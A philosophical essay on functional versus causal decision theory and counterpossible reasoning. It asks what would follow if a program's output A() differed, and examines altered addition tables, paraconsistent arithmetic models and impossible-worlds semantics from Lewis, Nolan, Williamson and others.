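Many decision theorists, including Lewis, think an agent should defect against a perfect copy of itself. Schwarz, who refereed a paper on Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory has struggled to gain traction in academic philosophy.

The case for defecting is that the other machine is in another room with its own circuits, so nothing this machine does will change what the other prints. If the other prints "cooperate", defecting earns 3 instead of 2. If it prints "defect", defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem includes a friend who can see into the closed box but can't signal to you. Imagine a similar friend who has seen what the other machine printed and wants this machine to do well. Whatever the other printed, the friend would hope that this machine defects.

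On this view, the small miracle is the right thing to suppose, because it changes only the act and its effects, and the copy's act is not one of those effects.

The miracle can be a malfunction because it is only a way of getting the act to happen. The neurons that raise Vera's hand also break the laws, and nobody objects to that. The flipped transistor, like the cosmic rays in Soares and Fallenstein's earlier example, doesn't affect the act's worth. So a causal decision theorist doesn't need a world where A() is different.

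Two cooperating machines earn 2 each, and two defecting machines earn only 1 each. The causal decision theorist replies that the cooperating machine was lucky in its partner and could have earned 3 by defecting against it. Yudkowsky reports a similar reply about Newcomb's problem, that the predictor makes people rich for being irrational, just as someone might pay a million dollars to anyone who believes the sky is green.

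Correlations can mislead. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. But the abscesses are caused by a gene that also makes people chew gum, and the gum protects against them. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone should therefore chew gum, although it would be bad news to learn that a friend does. For a causal decision theorist, the copy's output is like the gene, because the agent's act is evidence about that output but doesn't affect it.

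### The case for varying A()

Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the gum but not about the copy. The gene doesn't calculate what the agent will decide, so it would be the same if the agent's algorithm had a different output. The copy runs that algorithm, so its output would be different too. Yudkowsky adds that causal decision theorists would gladly bind themselves to take one box before the predictor studies them, but would see no point in binding themselves not to chew gum, so the two cases are not quite alike by their own standards.

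The same thing happens when an agent is copied. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that can rewrite its own code before and after someone copies it. Before the copying, causal decision theory recommends rewriting the code to cooperate, because this affects both machines and earns 2 instead of 1. Afterwards, it recommends leaving the code alone, because a rewrite would affect only one machine. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this kind of inconsistency over time as rational. Their position is reasonable, since the agent has less influence after the copying.

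Rewriting the code in advance also has a limit. Suppose a researcher has already copied the agent's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent still has time to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. If its original code leads it to do so, the researcher can work this out from his copy and won't release the virus. But an agent that follows causal decision theory thinks its decision has no effect on what the researcher learns from the old copy. So it doesn't rewrite itself, and the researcher can predict that it will pay.

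Yudkowsky and Soares have a more damaging example, adapted from a story popularized by Gibbard and Harper. Death can predict perfectly where people will be, and tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she knows that he will be waiting wherever she goes. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. If she lets the coin choose the city, she has a 50% chance of surviving, which she values at $1,000,000.

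If she follows causal decision theory, she won't pay a dollar for the coin, even though she knows she will die without it. She imagines changing her own destination while Death's stays the same, so at least one of the cities already seems to offer a 50% chance of survival. A defender of the theory can't blame this on luck, because nobody is comparing her with an agent in a better position.

The example is a strong reason not to hold Death's destination fixed, but it doesn't show that she has to imagine a different A(). Evidential decision theory also recommends buying the coin and cooperating with a copy, without supposing that anything in arithmetic is different. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that theory because, in its simplest form, it also advises against chewing gum. They want one rule that recommends both chewing gum and cooperating with the copy, and they get it by varying the output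 while the program stays the same.

Some critics object that nobody can control a mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a deterministic machine can perform only one act, yet causal decision theorists still let it imagine performing others. This is a fair reply about control, but there is a possible world where the transistor flips and no possible world where the function A() returns a different output.

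Whether anyone needs an arithmetical counterpart to Lewis's miracle therefore depends on which side is right about the copy. A causal decision theorist only has to suppose that a transistor behaved differently. People who want A() itself to vary have to say what else would be different if a theorem were false. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory answer the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

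## Why can arithmetic not be violated in just one place?

The miracle in Vera's brain has four useful features: it happens in a consistent world, it takes up little space, the past before it matches ours, and our laws hold again afterwards. To suppose that A() is 10, we would want a piece of false arithmetic with the same features. We can look for one by making the smallest change we can think of and seeing what happens to everything else.

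### One wrong entry in the addition table

PA has two rules for addition, which appear in this form in Tedder (2021), in *On Consistency and Decidability in Some Paraconsistent Arithmetics*:

x + 0 = x
x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Here S(y) is the successor of y. With the second rule we can fill in each row of the addition table from left to right. Once we know that 2 + 1 is 3, for example, 2 + 2 has to be the next number, 4.

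If we change only one entry in the table, so that 2 + 2 is 5, the second rule fails in exactly two places, because it connects each entry only to its neighbours in the row. If ⊕ is the altered operation, 2 ⊕ 1 is 3, so by the rule 2 ⊕ 2 should be 4, but it is 5. Then 2 ⊕ 3 should be one more than 2 ⊕ 2, but both are 5. (The calculations with altered tables and programs here and below are worked illustrations, not published results.)

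It is hard to imagine a smaller violation of arithmetic than 2 + 2 equalling 5 while every other sum stays the same. This rule is also consistent, since anyone could write a program that returns 5 when both inputs are 2 and otherwise adds normally. The order of the two numbers still makes no difference.

Facts of arithmetic have no dates, so we need a substitute for "before" and "after". The row provides one, because the rule gets each entry from the previous one. There are then two ways to continue after the wrong entry:

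| y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 2 + y | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| One wrong entry | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| One wrong step | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The row with one wrong step is the closest parallel to Lewis's war world. It matches the ordinary row up to 2 + 1, breaks the rule once by making 2 + 2 equal 5, and follows the rule from then on. But every entry from 2 + 2 onward is one too high. The order of addition also matters now, because 2 + 3 is 6 while 3 + 2, which is in an unchanged row, is still 5.

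The row with one wrong entry breaks the rule a second time and then returns to normal. By Lewis's criteria, this row is the closest to the actual one, because perfect match counts for more than avoiding a second small violation. Lewis thought that rejoining actual history would take a big miracle, since any event leaves widespread traces. Here it takes only one more broken step, because nothing in the row depends on 2 + 2 except the next entry.

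The traces of 2 + 2 = 4 are in other parts of arithmetic. Ordinary addition is associative, so (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). In the altered table, 2 ⊕ 2 is 5, so when a and b are both 2, (2 ⊕ 2) ⊕ c is 5 + c. If c is 1, that makes 6, but 2 ⊕ (2 ⊕ 1) is 2 ⊕ 3, which is 5. If c is 3, the two sides are 8 and 7. They agree when c is 0, and also when c is 2, because the wrong entry then affects both sides and each comes to 7. They differ for c = 1 and for every c above 2, so one wrong entry breaks associativity infinitely often.

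The violation also disrupts the order of the numbers. A number x is usually defined to be at most y if adding some number to x gives y. But no number added to 2 gives 4 any more, so 2 is not at most 4, even though 2 is at most 3 and 3 is at most 4.

Multiplication is repeated addition, so 2 × 2 should be (2 × 1) ⊕ 2, which is 5. If we keep the usual multiplication table, this rule fails at 2 × 2. If we apply the rule instead, 2 × 3 is 7, 2 × 4 is 9 and so on, while 3 × 2 is still 6.

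### How many laws does it break?

The size of the violation depends on which truths we count as laws. Tedder discusses Raphael Robinson's theory R, which has a separate axiom for every entry in the addition table. The only one of those axioms that fails is 2 + 2 = 4. (R also has an axiom that makes any two numbers comparable in size, and this fails for 2 and 4.) In PA, a single general rule for addition fails in two instances. If associativity is also a law, there are infinitely many violations.

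It would be odd to count only violations of axioms, because the distance between the altered table and the ordinary one would then depend on which axioms we chose. PA proves associativity from the two rules by induction, so a violation of associativity would not count. But it would count if mathematicians chose different axioms that included associativity, even if those axioms gave exactly the same theorems.

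Physicists can also state the same theory in different ways, but Lewis measured the size of a miracle by the extent and variety of its events, not by the number of laws it broke. Arithmetic has no events to measure in this way, only truths that are each connected to infinitely many others.

Weaker axioms don't allow 2 + 2 = 5 either. R has no principle of induction and proves much less than PA, but its axioms include 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 ≠ 5, so in classical logic it contradicts 2 + 2 = 5 just as PA does. Structures that satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain extra, infinitely large numbers after the ordinary ones don't help either, because everything PA proves is true in them, including A() = 5.

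### Is it still addition?

Exactly one operation on the natural numbers satisfies PA's two rules for addition, because the first rule gives the start of each row of the addition table and the second gives every later entry in turn. ⊕ is a different operation that already exists alongside addition, so we don't have to imagine another world to find it. When we imagine the world with the miracle, we are still thinking about Vera, with her own past, and about what would have happened if she had voted differently. It is much less clear that we can learn anything from ⊕ about what 2 + 2 would have been.

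The same thing happens with the program that returns 10 if its input is prime. We can write a multiplication table where 7 × 13 and 13 × 7 are 90 instead of 91 and everything else, including 7 × 12 = 84, is unchanged. The only other ways to get 91 are 1 × 91 and 91 × 1, so 91 is prime in this table. But the program doesn't use this table, and if a programmer changed it to use the table, it would be a different program.

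If two pebbles and two more pebbles always made five, it seems much more natural to say that an extra pebble appears whenever two pairs are put together than to say that 2 + 2 is 5. The extra pebble would be a physical miracle, and people in that world could detect it because they know that 2 + 2 is 4. A defender of 2 + 2 = 5 might still say that the sum is 5 there, on the grounds that addition is whatever happens when people put collections together.

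### Keeping the rules

Suppose that 2 + 2 is 5, and that "+" still means ordinary addition, with all its rules. Those rules also imply that 2 + 2 is 4, so 4 = 5. Adding 1 to both sides gives 5 = 6, then 6 = 7, and so on, so all the numbers from 4 upwards are equal. At this stage, 0, 1, 2 and 3 are still distinct.

But PA also has an axiom that different numbers have different successors, so we can subtract 1 from both sides. From 4 = 5 we get 3 = 4, then 2 = 3, then 1 = 2, and finally 0 = 1, which makes all numbers equal.

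The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson (not the Williamson of selective causal decision theory) used a descent like this to defend the view that every counterpossible is true. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) discusses his argument. In the example, someone is asked for 5 + 7 and answers 11. It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, the answer would have been wrong, and false that it would have been right. Williamson replies that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more steps of this kind lead to 0 = 1. So if the person had given 0 right answers, they would also have given 1.

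Berto and colleagues answer that Williamson's argument assumes far more of ordinary arithmetic than the other one. To conclude that the answer was wrong, we only have to assume that the person said 11 and that 11 is not 13. Williamson also has to assume that the usual facts about adding and subtracting 1 would still hold. Anyone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 is already supposing that addition works differently, so there is little reason to grant this assumption outside a mathematical proof.

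They are right that we don't have to keep the rules. But if 5 + 7 is 13 and 5 + 6 is still 11, we again have an addition table with a wrong entry, and we have to decide which other laws of addition fail too.

### Arithmetic with contradictions in it

Instead of changing the table, we could change the logic so that 2 + 2 = 5 can be true without making everything true. This requires a paraconsistent logic, which lacks explosion, the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* explains that a theory in such a logic can be inconsistent without being trivial, that is, without containing every sentence.

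Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (LP) is a well-known example. In LP a statement can be true, false, or both. This blocks the last step of the argument for explosion, the inference to Q from "P or Q" and the falsity of P. If P is both true and false, then "P or Q" is true because P is true, even if Q is only false.

In *Inconsistent models of arithmetic part I*, Priest (1997) showed that there are LP models that make every truth of ordinary arithmetic true and some further sentences true as well, and he classified the finite ones. Here a model is a structure that gives every sentence of the theory a truth value. We can build one for 4 = 5 as follows:

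1. Leave 0, 1, 2 and 3 as they are, and put all the numbers from 4 upwards into one lump. The model now has five elements.
2. Calculate as usual, and replace any result of 4 or more with the lump. So 1 + 2 is 3, but 2 + 2 and 3 + 3 are both the lump.
3. Count an equation as true if both sides give the same element. Count it as false if the elements on its two sides contain ordinary numbers that differ. An equation can meet both conditions.

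| Equation | True? | False? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 = 3 | Yes | No |
| 0 = 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 + 3 = 1000 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 = 4 | Yes | Yes |

Tedder calls such structures heap models. A heap model has a tail of ordinary numbers followed by a cycle, and this one has a tail of four numbers and a cycle of one element. These models work because of the Collapse Lemma, which he also states: merging numbers in this way can give a sentence an additional truth value but never takes one away. So every truth of ordinary arithmetic is still true in the five-element model, though many are now also false.

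The descent from 4 = 5 to 0 = 1 fails in LP because LP treats "if P, then Q" as "P is false or Q is true". "If 4 = 5, then 3 = 4" is true in the model, but only because 4 = 5 is false as well as true, so we can't use it to infer 3 = 4 from 4 = 5. In an earlier abstract, Tedder says that LP is badly suited to ordinary reasoning from axioms because it gives up this step (modus ponens) and nearly all the other usual inferences with conditionals.

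Restoring a stronger conditional brings back the descent. Vermeir's *Inconsistency-Adaptive Arithmetic* (1999) starts with a paraconsistent logic that allows modus ponens, then adds the Peano axioms and the equation L = L + 1 for some number L. Explosion is not available, but repeatedly subtracting 1 from both sides still leads to 0 = 1. His first repair weakens the axiom that allows the subtraction.

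### How far does the contradiction spread?

In the five-element model, supposing that 2 + 2 is 5 affects every number from 4 upwards. We can't avoid this by choosing another model, at least if a true equation means that both sides name the same thing. If 4 and 5 are the same thing, they have the same successor, so 5 and 6 are also the same thing, and so on.

Priest conjectured that all LP models of the truths of arithmetic essentially come from merging numbers in classical models. *On LP-Models of Arithmetic* (Paris and Sirokofskich 2008) refuted this. There are more inconsistent models than Priest thought, but the argument about successors applies to those too. In one of Paris and Sirokofskich's models, as Tedder describes it, almost every true equation is also false.

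Vermeir dislikes unnecessary contradictions and proposes a logic that keeps them to a minimum. It treats each statement as consistent until a proof shows otherwise, and then withdraws any conclusions that relied on its consistency. It also rejects a model if another model of the same axioms has only some of its contradictions and no new ones. This rule is rather like Lewis's preference for small miracles, and would exclude models where 1 + 2 = 3 is needlessly false. But the logic can't remove the contradictions above 4, because they follow from the supposition itself.

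Priest was interested in contradictions among very large numbers. Vermeir reports that Priest takes L to be larger than the number of combinations of fundamental particles in the universe, so that arithmetic is consistent for any number that could have a physical meaning. But the theory doesn't require contradictions to start there. Vermeir points out that we could add "t = t + 1" for any smaller t above 0, and the resulting theory would still not be trivial.

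A remote contradiction is also little help to someone supposing that A() is 10. The truths of arithmetic include A() = 5, so if A() = 10 is true as well, then 5 = 10 is true. The mildest way to merge numbers so that 5 = 10 leaves 0 to 4 alone and sorts the others into five groups by their remainder when divided by 5. One of these groups contains 5, 10, 15 and 1,000,000.

So in this model the five-dollar note is worth the same as the ten-dollar note, and the same as a million dollars. It is also worth a different amount from each, since these equations are false as well as true. The program was supposed to compare what it would get for returning 5 with what it would get for returning 10, but the model makes the two amounts equal.

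The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* describes another system of arithmetic, which Robert Meyer built on a logic without explosion. Meyer showed by elementary means that any contradictions it might contain could not affect numerical calculations. This result is reassuring for anyone worried that mathematics might be inconsistent, but it does nothing to make "A() = 10" true, because that is itself a claim about the result of a calculation.

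We can now compare these changes with a small miracle:

| | Is it consistent? | What does it break? | What stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle in Vera's brain | Yes | The laws, in a few neurons | The past; the laws hold again afterwards |
| One wrong entry | Yes, but for another operation | Two steps in a row, and infinitely many cases of associativity | Every other entry in the table |
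| One wrong step | Yes, but for another operation | One step in a row, and infinitely many cases where order shouldn't matter | The start of the row, and every other row |
| 4 = 5 in LP | No | The difference between any two numbers from 4 upwards | Every truth of arithmetic is still true |

### Changing one step of a program

Perhaps a program is a better place for a small violation than a table, because a program's steps come in an order and most look insignificant. If an algorithm violates the laws of logic to produce a different output, Soares and Fallenstein ask, "Which laws of logic, precisely, are violated", and how does the violation affect other algorithms?

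We can write a run of the program as a series of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, each of which records what is in memory and which instruction comes next. A step function f gives each state from the previous one:

sₙ₊₁ = f(sₙ).

If the code and the input are the same, then s₀ is the same. So if the program is to return 10, one of the later steps has to be different.

The result could be different in only one machine. Then f is unchanged, and the machine has computed it incorrectly. This is the same case as the flipped transistor, a hardware fault that leaves A() at 5.

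The alternative is to suppose that f itself is different, so that dividing 91 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 0. None of the other divisors the program tries goes into 91, so it treats 91 as prime and returns 10. But many other programs divide by 7. A calendar program does so to work out days of the week, and 91 days is exactly 13 weeks. With the new f, it calculates that 91 days after a Wednesday is a Thursday. It also calculates, correctly, that 92 days after a Wednesday is a Thursday, so it gives two Thursdays in a row.

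To avoid affecting the calendar, we could make the remainder 1 only when the entire contents of memory are exactly as they are when our program reaches this point. Hardly any other program will ever be in that state, so hardly anything else changes.

But this also leaves unchanged the outputs of some programs that we wanted to change. One copy may run on a different kind of processor. Another program may try the divisors in a different order, or look 91 up in a stored list of primes without dividing anything. These programs give the same answers as ours but never pass through the altered state, so they still return 5. We varied A() instead of flipping a transistor so that all of these outputs would change together. A change to f narrow enough to leave the calendar unaffected is too narrow to do this, and even a broad change to division wouldn't affect the program with the stored list.

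We would also have to choose which step to alter. The remainder could be wrong, or the program could find the right remainder but store a 1 where it should store a 0. It could also skip from 5 to 11 in its list of divisors, or read the stored 0 correctly and return 10 anyway. All these changes give A() = 10, but they have different consequences for other programs.

Lewis's criteria usually favour the latest miracle that will do, because it preserves the most history. For the run, that would mean altering the last step, where the program reads the 0 and chooses what to return. But this step is an ordinary "if" instruction, and almost every program contains some. Changing how such instructions work in general to make the program return 10 would do far more damage than a wrong remainder would.

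Besides, the order of the steps depends on how somebody happened to write the code. Two programs can always give the same answers but have different last steps, so the rule picks a different violation for each. Physical history has only one order of events, and Lewis's recipe relies on it.

A proof that A() = 5 raises the same problem as the program run it follows. Anyone who supposes that A() = 10 has to reject one of the proof's lines or refuse to draw a conclusion from them. A line that records one step of the program depends on rules that apply to every other program too. Rejecting that line means making an exception to one of those rules, and nothing in PA or the program specifies where the exception should go.

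Soares and Fallenstein don't answer their own question. They say it is unclear whether the question is meaningful, or whether any satisfactory general method for reasoning about counterpossibles exists, but they think a better theory of uncertainty about logic might help.

Soares and Fallenstein also give an example of a counterfactual that people seem to be able to judge without a method. P = NP is the claim, which most experts believe to be false, that whenever a computer can check a solution to a problem quickly, it can also find one quickly. If P = NP were true, much of the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. Soares and Fallenstein observe that this would still seem right even after a proof that P = NP is false. People who agree with it have not worked out which axiom would fail, or whether 2 + 2 would still equal 4.

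## Can one impossible world be closer than another?

People who say that cryptography would fail if P = NP were true would reject the claim that every password on the Internet would then be safe. But if P = NP is false, it is false in every possible world, so Lewis's rule makes both conditionals true.

Lewis defended this result in *Counterfactuals* (1973). Such conditionals are vacuously true, meaning they are true only because nothing could be a counterexample to them. Timothy Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* quotes Lewis's short argument for the case where the antecedent contradicts itself: a counterfactual seems true whenever its antecedent logically implies its consequent, and a contradiction logically implies anything.

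For the program that returns 5, "if A() were 10, I would get ten dollars" and "if A() were 10, I would get nothing" are both vacuously true. If the program is certain that A() is 5, its score for returning 10 is again the sum of every outcome on its list. With outcomes of $0, $5 and $10, that sum is 15, while returning 5 scores 5. The advice therefore depends on how the list is written. Adding "loses $1,000" lowers the score for returning 10 to −985, even though there is no danger of losing anything. Splitting the $10 outcome into "gets $10 and it rains" and "gets $10 and it stays dry" instead raises the score to 25.

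### Letting impossible worlds in

The best-known alternative keeps Lewis's rule and adds impossible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives a common definition of these as ways things could not have been. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, proposes that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. A counterpossible is then true if its consequent holds in the closest worlds where its antecedent holds.

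Nolan's main example is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which means using a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. This is mathematically impossible. Still, it seems true that if Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that every proposition would have been true. For Nolan's theory to agree, some worlds where Hobbes succeeds must be closer to ours than others. He succeeds in the explosion world, because every proposition is true there, but Nolan thinks that world is about as unlike ours as anything we can conceive. A world just like ours except for Hobbes's secret success is much closer, and it may be closer still if later mathematicians also failed to prove that he couldn't have succeeded.

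Nolan calls his approach modest because it keeps classical logic. A contradiction still entails everything, but "if the contradiction were true, everything would be true" can be false. He thinks it would be a mistake to weaken logic instead, since people can wonder what would happen if any given law of logic failed. There is a formal system in which "A, therefore A" is not a valid inference, and logicians can work out what would follow if that system were correct.

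He also tentatively suggests that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is, a rule he calls the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. With this condition, counterfactuals with possible antecedents work just as they did for Lewis. For example, it is still true that if Nolan had no legs, he could not walk, because the impossible worlds where he has no legs but walks anyway are farther away than the possible worlds where he has no legs.

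The condition also matters for a program. If the program evaluates what would happen if its machine *printed* "10", the closest world is still the one with the flipped transistor, because that world is possible. The program reaches a world where A() is 10 only if it explicitly supposes that A() is 10. Even for "if every copy of this program printed '10'", the closest world is one where all the machines have faults at once, because the condition treats a world with the biggest physical miracle as closer than a world with the smallest mathematical one.

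Nolan doubts that people always follow the condition. He thinks intuitionistic logic, which does not accept that every statement is either true or false, is wrong. But suppose mathematicians came to prefer it and it led them to breakthroughs in many fields, including technology they could not have developed otherwise. It might seem reasonable to say that the logic would then turn out to be correct. On the strict condition, this is false, because there is a possible world where the breakthroughs happen and the logic is still wrong. Nolan suspects that a slightly impossible world is sometimes closer than a very bizarre possible one. If so, a single error in arithmetic might be a smaller departure from the actual world than simultaneous faults in a thousand machines, but we would need a way to compare the two.

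### Counterpossibles in mathematics

The case for false counterpossibles does not have to rest on odd stories about Hobbes. The philosopher Matthias Jenny takes examples from computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot work out. A problem is decidable if some program always gives the right answer to it. The halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop, and the validity problem asks whether a given statement of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") is a logical truth. Neither problem is decidable. Now compare two claims:

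- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too.
- If the validity problem were decidable, there would be a program that could tell whether any statement of arithmetic is true.

"If there were a procedure for deciding validity, the halting problem would be solvable" seems true, while "If there were a procedure for deciding validity, every question of arithmetic would be decidable" seems false. Proofs support both judgements. A program that could call on a procedure for validity could use it to solve the halting problem, but no such program could decide every question of arithmetic. If every counterpossible is true, both claims are true, and they no longer express a difference that mathematicians care about.

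A defender of vacuous truth can answer that mathematicians don't need counterfactuals to state this difference. Mathematicians imagine a program with an "oracle", a table of correct answers that it can look up, and ask what else it could then decide. No program could produce the table, but it exists as a mathematical object, so the question involves no contradiction. This is a good answer to the claim that computability theory needs false counterpossibles. It also helps explain why the judgements are so firm, since anyone in doubt can check them against the definition.

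### Williamson's defence

Williamson has a more general argument than Lewis's. In the standard theory, all that matters about a sentence, when it appears inside a counterfactual, is the set of possible worlds where it is true. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Whether "if A were true, C would be true" holds should depend only on the worlds where A is true, and on which of those also make C true.
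2. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, whatever C says.
3. So all counterpossibles with any consequent at all have the same truth value.
4. "If A were true, A would be true" is surely true, even when A is impossible.
5. So every counterpossible is true.

Anyone who admits impossible worlds can reject the starting point, because two sentences may be true in the same possible worlds but in different impossible ones. Williamson thinks this has a serious drawback. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus. "If Hesperus exploded tonight, so would the Moon" and "if Phosphorus exploded tonight, so would the Moon" should be both true or both false, because they are about the planet and not its names. Yet a theory that allows an impossible world where Hesperus is not Phosphorus has to let a change of name alter the truth of some counterfactuals. He thinks it unlikely that the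 choice of name matters to a counterfactual only when its antecedent is impossible.

This objection applies directly to A(). The expressions "A()" and "5" refer to the same number, so if we can always substitute one for the other, "if A() were 10" means the same as "if 5 were 10". An agent that wants to imagine a different output without also imagining that five dollars is ten dollars therefore needs counterfactuals that are sensitive to how it describes the number. Williamson is right that ordinary counterfactuals mostly aren't.

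He also points out that mathematicians rely on counterpossibles in proofs. In one version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime, we reason that if p were the largest prime, every prime would divide p!, the product of the numbers from 1 to p. No prime would then divide p! + 1, so p! + 1 would be prime. But it would also not be prime, because it is larger than p. The proof needs both of these counterfactuals to be true. If we judge them by impossible worlds where the consequences of a supposition don't have to hold, it is unclear why either should be true, and mathematicians don't check which impossible world is closest before finishing the proof.

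### Why false counterpossibles might only seem false

Williamson still has to explain why so many counterpossibles seem false. He thinks people judge a conditional by supposing its antecedent and asking whether they accept its consequent. Once they accept "if A were true, C would be true", they therefore reject "if A were true, C would be false", and he cites psychological evidence that people do treat such pairs as inconsistent. This method works well when A is possible, but it makes people reject true conditionals when A is impossible.

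For example, it seems false that if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But there is also an argument that it is true. Since 288 is 3 × 96, if 3 divided 289 it would also divide the difference, 1, and a number that divides 1 divides everything, including 290. Williamson thinks people accept whichever conclusion they reach first and stop looking, and that believers in impossible worlds then mistake the shorter argument for the closer world.

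He compares this with "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs". It sounds false, but logicians have learned to call it true, because Oxford has no dolphins and so none without arms and legs. They overruled their first reaction because they had a good general theory of "every", and he thinks philosophers should do the same with "if".

The explanation is convincing for 289, where either argument takes only a few lines. However, Williamson's theory concerns what conditionals mean, and if he is right, those about A() are true but useless for choosing. Even an agent that accepts the explanation would need another way to compare its options.

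### Does the context matter?

Berto, French, Priest and Ripley also reply to Williamson's argument about 5 + 7 by saying that the truth of a counterpossible depends on the context. They say the answer 11 would be right only in a special context where all the usual rules of arithmetic still apply, and that Williamson has not shown that we are in one.

Nolan has since defended a similar view, but he is more willing to grant that Williamson's argument creates the context it requires. A logic teacher who has proved a conclusion from some premises can naturally sum up by saying "if the premises were true, the conclusion would be true". In what Nolan calls a logic classroom context, worlds that obey the laws of logic count as closest, so valid arguments give true conditionals, however absurd the premises. This accounts for the proof about primes, but it doesn't follow that the same conditionals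 are true in every other context.

He contrasts this with an example adapted from Sara Bernstein. Avery, a mathematician, spends years trying to prove a conjecture that is false, and his university refuses him a permanent post. His colleagues, who know how the committee works, say that if he had proved the conjecture, he would have got the post. They would not say that he would soon have become president of the university. A younger colleague could learn something useful from this conversation, but it would not help her to be told that Avery's conjecture entails 0 = 1.

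Williamson had already considered the appeal to context and found it too convenient, since it could protect almost any view from almost any argument. He also notes that the contradiction at the end of the proof about primes should change the context, yet the proof remains convincing. Still, Nolan's account has the advantage of letting the mathematician's conditionals and the committee's both be true in the conversations where people use them, while Williamson has to say that Avery's colleagues are wrong to deny that he would have become president.

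Some contexts even have exact rules for reasoning from a contradiction. Nolan discusses the old way of teaching calculus with an infinitely small number ε, which counts as different from zero in one line and as zero in the next. Suppose a car's speed after t seconds is t² metres per second. To find its acceleration, we calculate

((t + ε)² − t²) / ε = 2t + ε.

We can divide by ε only if it isn't zero, but we then drop it as if it were zero, which leaves 2t. After five seconds the acceleration is therefore 10 metres per second squared. A student who answers 35, reasoning that a contradiction entails everything, has not understood the question.

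But here, as with oracles, a consistent method gives the same answers and shows which uses of ε are safe. Avery's colleagues have no such method, but they have long experience of committees and new proofs. A program that works out what would follow if A() were 10 has neither the method nor the experience. It also has no conversation to settle what it should keep fixed, so its designer has to decide.

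### Worlds that obey a logic

To get useful advice from impossible worlds, the program needs "if A() were 10, I would get ten dollars" to be true and the same conditional with any other dollar amount to be false. It also needs each of the closest worlds to contain exactly one amount. If a world contained two, the probabilities of the different amounts could add up to more than 1, and if it contained none, they could add up to less than 1.

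Suppose first that every world keeps the axioms of PA and contains whatever follows from them by classical logic. A world where A() is 10 also contains A() = 5, and therefore every other sentence. The explosion world is the only one left. The program gets $0, $5 and $10 there, so its scores are the same as on Lewis's view. Robert Stalnaker's theory worked like this from the start. As Williamson notes, it included one "absurd world" where everything is true and used it to judge all counterpossibles. We could avoid the explosion by giving up some of PA's axioms, but we would have to choose which ones, just as we had to choose where to put a wrong entry in the addition table.

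Perhaps the worlds should obey a weaker logic. Mares (1997), in *Who's Afraid of Impossible Worlds?*, extends Lewis's theory this way, using Priest's logic LP as its base. Bjerring, in *On Counterpossibles*, sketches a version with many logics, each with its own collection of worlds. If we suppose that intuitionistic logic is correct, we look only at worlds that contain everything that follows from their contents by intuitionistic logic. This gives sensible results about rival logics. For example, if intuitionistic logic were correct, a contradiction would still not be true.

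The supposition that A() is 10 doesn't mention a logic, so it is less clear which worlds we should look at. Intuitionistic logic can also follow a program step by step, but it keeps explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies everything, so it leads back to the world where everything is true. In LP, if we keep all the truths of arithmetic, five dollars equals ten dollars.

Other logics are likely to face the same difficulty. If a logic is strong enough to derive what other programs do, it can normally derive A() = 5 as well. Even if explosion fails, the world then contains both A() = 5 and A() = 10, and if the payoffs can also be derived, the program gets both five dollars and ten. If the logic is too weak to derive A() = 5, it will also be hard to derive what any other program would do in response, which is often what the agent wants to know.

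### Worlds that are only slightly wrong

Proving that A() is 5 might take millions of steps, so we might hope for a world where A() is 10 and the contradiction is so many steps away that it causes no problems.

Vander Laan (1997), in *The Ontology of Impossible Worlds*, matches impossible worlds with classes of propositions that are inconsistent but maximal. A maximal world is never silent: for every statement, it contains either that statement or its negation, and perhaps both. Bjerring proves that no maximal world can be subtly inconsistent. If its contents violate the logic of "not" and "and", it must contain at least one of these simple mistakes:

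- a statement P together with "not P"
- "P and Q" together with "not P" or "not Q"
- P and Q together with "not both P and Q".

If a maximal world contained none of these, we could count a simple statement as true exactly when the world contains it. Every statement built from simple ones would then also be true exactly when the world contains it, so the world would be consistent after all.

These mistakes affect which counterpossibles are true. Suppose there is a single closest world where intuitionistic logic is correct and "P and Q" is true. That world is inconsistent, so it contains one of the simple mistakes. The theory then implies that if intuitionistic logic were correct and "P and Q" were true, that mistake would be true. But intuitionistic logic doesn't permit any of these mistakes. We might say instead that several worlds tie for closest, each with a different mistake. Then no particular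 mistake would definitely be true, but we still couldn't say of each one that it would definitely not be true.

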